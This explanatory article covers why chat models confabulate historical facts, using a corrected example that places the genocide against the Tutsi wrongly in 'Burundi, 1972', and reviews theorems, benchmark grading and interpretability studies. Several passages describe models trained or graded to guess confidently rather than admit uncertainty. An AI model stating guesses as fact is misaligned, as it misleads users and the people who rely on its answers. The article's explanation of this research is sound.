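# Confabulation in chat models: how they come to state false historical facts, and how such errors are measured and reduced

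## What it means for a chat model to confabulate a historical fact

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary written language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it. Chat models get most well-known facts right, but they occasionally state something false just as fluently and confidently, so readers can't detect the error from the wording. Researchers call such an error a hallucination or a confabulation.

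Suppose someone asks a model where and when the genocide against the Tutsi took place, and the model answers "Burundi, 1972" (a constructed example, not a real model's output). The correct answer is Rwanda, from April to July 1994. The official name includes both the country and the year. The UN General Assembly marks the "1994 Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda" and also recalls the Hutu and others who died because they opposed it, according to the 2018 UN press release *General Assembly Designates 7 April International Day of Reflection on 1994 Genocide*.

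Burundi is Rwanda's southern neighbour and has the same main ethnic groups. Between April and August 1972, its Tutsi-controlled army killed between 100,000 and 300,000 Hutu, which many historians also call a genocide. In late 1993, Hutu in Burundi killed large numbers of Tutsi after the assassination of the country's president. So the false answer combines real parts. Burundi did have a mass killing in 1972, but adding "against the Tutsi" is a grave error because it turns the group in power that year into the victims.

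Place and year suit an example of this kind because no serious historian disputes them, whereas the death toll is disputed. Most scholarly estimates put the number of Tutsi killed in Rwanda between 500,000 and 662,000, but at the meeting that adopted the genocide's official name, the Rwandan delegate spoke of more than a million victims and the American delegate of 800,000. A model that gives one of these figures is repeating a claim whose evidence is disputed rather than inventing a fact.

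### Confabulation, hallucination and "bullshit"

A confabulation, as the term is used here, is a false statement of fact that a model presents as true, with no sign of an intent to deceive. A model that wrongly answers "I am not sure, perhaps Burundi" has not confabulated, and one that declines to guess has abstained. "Hallucination" is a more common and broader term that also covers other errors, such as a summary that contradicts its source document.

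The narrower word, "confabulation", comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients, many of them with amnesia after brain damage, who report things that never happened, believe what they say and don't intend to mislead anyone. Parts of this clinical picture fit the Burundi answer fairly well. The false memories are seldom fantastic, and patients mostly build them from things that did happen to them. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder common after years of heavy drinking, also tend to confabulate when they should answer "I don't know". The comparison is weaker in another respect, because these patients make errors about episodes in their own lives and much less about general knowledge, while a chat model has no personal past to remember.

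The US standards agency NIST adopted the clinical term "confabulation" in its profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements, so it is nearly as broad as "hallucination". A footnote says some commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, though the same objection could apply to "confabulation", which doctors use to describe patients.

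A more specific objection to the term "hallucination" is that it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) make this objection in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* and endorse an earlier proposal to use "confabulation" instead. They then classify model errors by human biases, including suggestibility, where a falsehood in the prompt appears in the answer, and the availability heuristic, where the model relies on whatever its training text repeats most. Their evidence is mostly illustrative conversations, so these labels are analogies rather than tested mechanisms. They also still describe the model as if it had a mind, writing that it confabulates "with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt".

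The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both words. They call ChatGPT's output bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. In a passage reprinted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, from a bullshitter, who misrepresents what he is up to and may even say something true. Hicks and his co-authors are confident only of a weaker claim, that the output is "soft" bullshit, which is produced with indifference to truth and no intention to mislead. They object that "confabulation" suggests something unusual happens when a model errs, as if it were filling a gap in memory, although the same word-by-word prediction also produces its true answers.

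*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent. The soft version of the concept partly avoids this objection because it does not require intentions. But a rock is also indifferent to truth, so what distinguishes the model must be that its text looks like assertion. The objection to the term "confabulation" is the more interesting part of the case because measurements can help test it. If a model's internal state differs between an answer it recalls and one it makes up, then the claim that "the same process" produces both is true only at a coarse level of description.

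Engineers also have reason to want clearer terms. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) divides hallucinations into factual errors, unfaithfulness to a source and faulty logic. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, prefer a single definition: inaccurate internal modelling of a world, in a form that the user can observe. This definition is useful because it requires anyone who counts errors to first specify which world the answers should match. That is easy to do for the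 year of the genocide but hard for the death toll.

Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly, but their definitions conflict. Kim and colleagues use the term for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded. The researchers who developed semantic entropy, a method for detecting confabulations, use it for arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. A model that confidently gave the same wrong answer every time, such as "Burundi, 1972", however the question was worded, would be confabulating in the first sense but not the second.

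### How a chat model produces an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The random draw is called sampling. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

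*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take invented numbers: after "The genocide against the Tutsi took place in", let "Rwanda" be 15 times as likely as "Burundi" at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the ratio falls to the square root of 15, a little under 4, and at temperature 0.5 it rises to 225. At temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

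Because the model writes one token at a time, the second half of its answer depends on the first. Once it has written "Burundi", it computes the year for a sentence about Burundi, and "1972" is a good continuation of that sentence. A single wrong token can therefore lead to an answer whose parts are consistent with each other but don't match the question.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody enters facts individually, and the model contains no list in which one could look up Rwanda. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which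 also affects when it abstains. Unless the product can search the web or consult documents, the model must answer from its parameters alone, and researchers call a question asked under these conditions closed-book.

A model's parameters stay fixed between questions, but its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, change with every text. For each token, the model keeps a list of thousands of activations, called the residual stream, which each of its dozens of layers reads and adds to. This list is a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some properties of the text, such as whether a name is familiar, correspond to directions in that space. The further the vector extends in one of these directions, the more strongly the property is present. To find directions without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder,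 to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of directions. Each entry is called a feature, and many features match something a person can name, such as a particular country. Steering means changing the activations while the model writes, usually by replacing a vector *x* with *x* + *αv*, where *v* is a chosen direction and *α* sets the strength.

### Five routes to "Burundi, 1972"

The same false answer can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

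The model may never have learned the fact because its training text omitted it or mentioned it too rarely. The probabilities then reflect only what such sentences usually contain, here an African country and a plausible year. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the passage. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the one with a billion parameters had not stored 85% of them, and the one with 27 billion had not stored 23%. The genocide in Rwanda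 should be easier than the average fact in that sample, so ignorance is a poor explanation for a large model's error, though a believable one for a very small model's.

A large model is more likely to have learned the fact but retrieved a different one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the Wikipedia facts when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. This share depends partly on the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at one of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly, two of which ran in the reverse direction. Still, the models had clearly stored many facts that they did not recall when asked an ordinary question.

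Rewording the question is an easier test, because it doesn't require knowing where the fact appeared in the model's training data. Kim and colleagues reworded trivia questions that two mid-sized models had answered wrongly, taking care not to add hints, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models gave the right one at least once for 62% of the errors, which Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions. For another 36%, the models stayed wrong and never expressed doubt, and for the remaining 2% they expressed doubt at least once. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed wrong and confident fell from 36% to 4%, almost entirely because the models now expressed doubt.

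One right answer is weak proof of knowledge, though. For the median question in their data, only 17% of the rewordings got a correct answer from one model and 13% from the other, and a model that alternates between two neighbouring countries will sometimes answer Rwanda by chance. For the running example, it would be better to ask many times and count how often each answer appears. Getting "Rwanda, 1994" nineteen times out of twenty would suggest that the wrong answer was an unlucky draw, while an even split would suggest real competition between two memories. Finding where that competition arises requires following the country and the year through the model's layers.

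The model may also have accurately learned a false claim from its training text. Some commentators on 1972 attribute genocidal intent only to the Hutu insurgents whose uprising came before the massacres, so a large corpus may well contain sentences that place a genocide against the Tutsi in Burundi in that year. The model would probably state such an error confidently and repeat it when the question was reworded. Kim and colleagues' test could not distinguish this error from a fact the model never learned. Only a search of the training text could do so, and most developers don't release that text.

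Unlike the question in the example, a user's question can contain a false premise. If a user asks why the genocide against the Tutsi in Burundi began in 1972, a model that accepts the premise will explain an event that did not happen. Many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark similarly answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Asking the model again without the false premise tests whether it had the correct fact. A paraphrase that keeps the premise does not test this. If the model then gives Rwanda and 1994, it had the fact but did not use it to correct the user.

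Finally, someone may have altered the model's activations. A researcher who steers a model by adding a vector to its activations can make it answer "Burundi, 1972" without changing its training, its parameters or the question. This cause is the easiest to establish, because the researcher can remove the vector, ask the same question with the same random draws, and see whether the right answer returns. The researcher can also increase the vector's strength gradually and note when the answer changes. Ordinary users will not encounter this kind of error unless the company behind the product steers its model.

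## How training and grading reward confident guesses

Chat models often give a single confident answer when they could say "I don't know" or, if unsure between two countries, name both. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They prove that pretraining leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They also argue that these errors survive post-training because the usual tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Their revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), added experiments on four commercial models.

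### Why pretraining produces errors

The proof compares writing statements with checking them. A writer who never states a falsehood must in some sense be able to tell true statements from false ones. So where true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a model that has to produce statements will produce some false ones.

Let X be the set of all plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. X consists of the valid texts V, which include "I don't know", and the errors E. The numbers of texts in these two sets are |V| and |E|. Let p be the probability distribution of the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. Let p̂ be the distribution of the pretrained model, so that p̂(x) is the probability that the model writes the text x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

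Kalai and colleagues call the checking task Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training text, and half are errors, all equally likely. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. A language model needs no extra training for this, because its own probabilities can supply the labels: count a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Let errᵢᵢᵥ be the share of items that this rule labels wrongly. Then

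err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, in a weak sense. Let A be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the language it was meant to imitate.

The proof is short because the labelling rule can make only two kinds of error. One is accepting a false text, which happens when the model writes that text with a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. The test presents any particular false text with probability 1/(2|E|), so each one the rule accepts adds more than twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

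The rule can also reject a valid text. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the cut-off. Valid texts in B contribute p(B)/2 to errᵢᵢᵥ, since only half of the test items come from the training distribution. The total probability the model assigns to B differs from p(B) by δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. Errors account for the rest, which is at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

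For example, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and never abstains. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the rule labels them all as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No text lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. By the bound, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, about 99.726%.

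The bound is informative only if δ is small, and the usual training objective tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts in A by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. They show that δ equals the steepness of the cross-entropy curve at s = 1. If δ were not zero, a small change in s would lower the cross-entropy, so training would move a sufficiently flexible model in that direction. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

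The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always writes "I don't know". Such a model puts all its probability on a text that is rare in the training data, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. It would also be useless at predicting text. The theorem thus describes a conflict between imitating the training text well and never stating a falsehood.

### Birthdays, and facts that appear once

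A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by choosing the correct answer to each question at random, independently of the others. In their model, if a question's answer never occurs in the training text, the text gives no information about it, so no learning method could do better than guess.

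A model will face such questions more often if its training text leaves more out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. The singleton rate, which applies the same idea to facts, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. N counts every mention, so a celebrity's birthday that appears a thousand times adds a thousand to N.

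If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues conclude, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays m is 364, which costs about half a percentage point. The next correction depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 million training examples it is about 1.5 points, which leaves a bound of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With one million it is nearly 12 points, which leaves less than 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore a rounded figure that suits very large training sets.

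The singletons indicate how much is missing from the training data, but a model can still get the singletons themselves right. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that remembers every birthday in its training data, including those that appear once, and guesses only the rest. Its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N, so in this idealised setting the lower bound is almost as high as it could be.

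Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a simpler version, without questions or abstention. Their example was a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such sentences occur only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. The theorem assumes that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts and that all unseen statements are roughly equally likely to be true. In an ideal case, with 99% probability, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus three terms: the model's miscalibration, 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, and 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents.

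Kalai and Vempala noted that their theorem gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that usually appear more than once in the training text, or about systematic facts such as sums. References to books and articles usually appear many times, since authors and libraries list them in many places, yet early chat models were notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited capacity might be the cause, since a model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides titles. For the same reason, a model could benefit from looking facts up in a database, even one that contains only facts from its training text.

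*Innovation* (2026) separates the question of whether a calibrated model must make errors from the question of how many it must make. It strengthens the earlier result on the first question and derives new lower bounds on the error rate. When some facts are much more likely to come up than others, the error term in the earlier theorem grows with the size of the corpus. For a large enough corpus, that theorem no longer guarantees any errors, so it cannot rule out that collecting more text would get rid of hallucinations.

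### Which historical errors this explains

The theorem describes what happens with obscure events, such as a massacre in a single village that one local newspaper reported and no historian has written about. A large corpus may mention thousands of such events only once each and omit others entirely. When a base model has to complete a sentence about an omitted event, it will usually supply a plausible year, and that year will often be wrong.

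The numbers are less clear-cut for historical facts than for birthdays because the number of plausible wrong answers, m, varies with the question. If any of 50 years is plausible, m is 49 and the correction, 2/m, is about 4 percentage points. If the question is which of four neighbouring countries an event took place in, m is 3, the correction is 67 points, and the bound is above zero only if most of the facts are singletons. Historical facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. The name of a president or a rebel group narrows down the year, so a model can often do better than chance on an event that is absent from its training text.

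The singleton rate cannot explain why a model would answer "Burundi, 1972" when asked about the genocide against the Tutsi, because Rwanda and 1994 appear together in many documents. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about country capitals, where the singleton rate is zero. The bound is then uninformative, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Results from Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the strongest models' errors come from failed recall rather than missing facts.

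The Is-It-Valid comparison also allows for another cause of error, a model that represents the facts poorly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and both openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

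A modern model processes the whole question, but a milder form of this problem could still affect it. If its activations barely differed between a question about the genocide against the Tutsi and one about the killing of Hutu in 1972, it would sometimes give one event's country and year for the other. A theorem about error rates can't show whether this happens, because that depends on the model's internal workings. The proof assumes the training text contains no false claims, to show that errors would arise anyway.

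### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished chat model. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never confabulate. Post-training can move a model in that direction, though the model then loses the calibration that the theorem depends on. In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues address why post-training doesn't go far enough.

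Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and its average score equals its probability of being right. Even guessing a person's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors, so "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing false facts. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release, and Kalai and colleagues compare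 the resulting model to a student who is always taking an exam.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can place a model above one that makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini's accuracy was almost five points higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point, a penalty of just over 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score in the ordinary test was due to its abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

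Human preferences may add to the pressure to guess confidently. Much post-training relies on a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers human raters prefer. Raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the reward model inherits this bias. Training can then make answers sound more confident without making them more accurate.

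### Stating the price of an error

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as in versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in the main benchmarks and stating the rule in each question. The rule uses a confidence target t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

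With this penalty, answering pays off exactly when the answer is more than t likely to be right. An answer that is right with probability q has the expected score

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula gives 3, and so does the *Nature* version.) Suppose a model is 60% sure of the year of a massacre. At t = 0.75 its expected score for naming the year is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At t = 0.5 the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and it should answer.

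Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four reasoning models to see whether such a rule would change which models score well. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question without the remedy and, after the arrow, with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
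|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, although it reduces their errors. It improves every other score. The small gains in the column for the rule with no penalty are weaker evidence for the remedy, because they come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

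Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by nine points, which suggests that it held back many correct answers by default. All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but the increase was far too small. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

### Errors that fine-tuning adds

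Post-training can also damage a model's existing knowledge. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example questions and answers, some of which may contain facts the model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. For each of a large set of questions, they collected 170 answers from the model using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

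The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. Learning a few unknown facts did little harm, but as the model learned more of them, its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly. A simple regression estimates that learning a training set of only unknown facts lowers accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, while learning one of only known facts raises it by 7.3 points. With only unknown facts in the training set, test accuracy was 37.5% when training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

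Later experiments found the same effect in other models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. With 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, which contain facts only incidentally, the drop was 7.4 points. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model had stored about earlier ones, and that mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented this. By contrast, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known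 facts late in training eased the problem.

Kaplan and colleagues used invented facts to test why new facts have this effect. When the facts concerned made-up places with natural-sounding names, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, the model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. When the places had random strings of characters for names, the model lost almost none of its existing knowledge, even after a million new facts. This points to interference between similar entities. If fine-tuning had simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knew, any unknown facts should have caused the errors. If the model had run out of capacity, the number of new facts should have mattered most.

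The result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches bluffing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors on facts the model had known before, and bluffing would show up mainly on questions it could never answer. But interference is more relevant to the Burundi answer. If interference works the same way for historical events, a model fine-tuned on a new archive about Burundi would be more likely to get facts about Rwanda wrong than one fine-tuned on an archive about medieval Norway.

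### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to a reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, a guess can earn a reward but "I don't know" cannot. This scoring has a stronger effect in training than in a benchmark, because a reward changes the model's parameters directly, while a benchmark affects the model only through its developers' choices.

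Writing out their reasoning helps models avoid some errors. Kalai and colleagues report that, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. But written-out reasoning will not produce a date that the model never learned, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when neither reasoning nor a web search finds the answer.

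The SimpleQA results suggest that reasoning alone does little to determine how readily a model guesses. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 63.2%. The four models in the penalty experiment also reason before answering, and all of them were overconfident when errors were heavily penalized. These figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in their data, their size and the rest of their training. Isolating it would require comparing versions of the same model before and after reasoning training, with wrong answers and abstentions counted separately.

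### Objections to the theory

Chat models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a blog post about the 2025 paper from OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors did their research. The post adds that no model can be perfectly accurate, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, also rejects the idea that chat models will always make things up, although its title suggests otherwise.

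Whether a model counts as calibrated depends on how finely one groups its statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that if all statements go into a single group, even a model that gives each of them the same probability can pass. The δ of the 2025 theorem is similarly lenient, which helps the proof because a weaker requirement lets the bound apply to more models. Checking that real models meet the requirement for whole statements of fact is harder, because a fact can be worded in a vast number of ways. The GPT-4 measurements cover only multiple-choice answers. The best support so far comes from simulations by Miao and Kearns, in which errors rose with the share of novel facts in the training data, as the theory predicts.

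The theorem also covers only plausible statements, and it assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data answer them. The first restriction is harmless, since Kalai and colleagues show that the proof still works if the model can also write nonsense. They argue that error rates should be even higher in real conditions, where the other two assumptions may not hold. That is reasonable for falsehoods in the data but less certain for the choice of questions. If users ask mostly about famous events and the training text is full of obscure ones, users could see an error rate well below the singleton rate.

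The claim about grading has weaker support than the theorem. The penalty experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one remedy. It doesn't show that any developer rejected a remedy for that reason, or how much of the remaining error rate is due to benchmarks. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

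Others doubt that better grading would be enough. Wei Xing argues in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* that estimating uncertainty takes much more computation than guessing and that business incentives in consumer AI discourage it. The remedy in the penalty experiment, for example, needs two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary chat model writes one answer. The extra computation is easier to justify where a mistake could do serious harm, as in medicine, than in casual conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be, so a test that always states the penalty is unlike ordinary use.

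Changing the grading also works only as far as a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In the study by Kim and colleagues, allowing "I don't know" as an answer revealed doubt about most of the persistent errors, but the few that stayed confident are harder to reduce this way. A model that was 95% sure of "Burundi, 1972" would, by its own estimate, be right to answer even at t = 0.9, and it would lose nine points for the wrong answer.

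## How a model recalls a country and a year, and how recall goes wrong

A model that has stored the right country and year can still recall them incorrectly and give a wrong answer, such as "Burundi, 1972". To study recall, researchers interrupt a model's computation at chosen points and measure how the answer changes. This requires access to the model's activations, so most of these experiments use small open models.

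### From the event's name to the answer

Researchers divide a prompt such as "The genocide against the Tutsi took place in" into a subject (the name of the event) and a relation ("took place in"). The model has to supply the matching attribute, which could be either "Rwanda" or "1994". This example assumes that the model gives the country first.

Each layer adds two things to the residual stream. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. The vector for token *i* after layer ℓ is

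*x*ᵢ(ℓ) = *x*ᵢ(ℓ − 1) + *a*ᵢ(ℓ) + *m*ᵢ(ℓ),

where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the MLP. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token, "in", and only attention can carry information there from the event's name.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the subject, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored single activations from an undisturbed run. If restoring an activation brought the right answer back, that activation carried information the answer depends on. The tracing pointed to MLPs at the last token of the subject. When they edited the model's parameters to change a fact, the edits also worked best at that token, in the middle layers. The editing result is weaker evidence than it seems, because other researchers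 later changed facts by editing layers where tracing had not located them.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets from there to the answer. They took about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly and as many that GPT-J (6 billion) completed correctly, and disabled parts of each model in turn. Their results suggest that recall happens in three steps.

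In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject gathers information about the subject. Geva and colleagues translated this vector into its 50 highest-scoring words, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of these words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

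Next, information about the relation moves to the last token. Blocking this step reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. In later layers, attention draws the requested attribute from the subject, and blocking that path reduced the probability by up to 60%. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer ranked the right answer first for 68% of the facts. At the subject, the same answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so much of the selection happens in attention.

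If the account holds for historical events, the vector at "Tutsi" would come to favour words such as "Rwanda", "1994" and "Hutu", and probably "Burundi" too, since many Tutsi live there. Attention at "took place in" would then have to pick out the right country. The model could fail because the early layers gathered too little about the event, or because later attention picked the wrong item. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these "knowledge enrichment" and "answer extraction" hallucinations. Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers, so their experiments don't measure how often either failure occurs.

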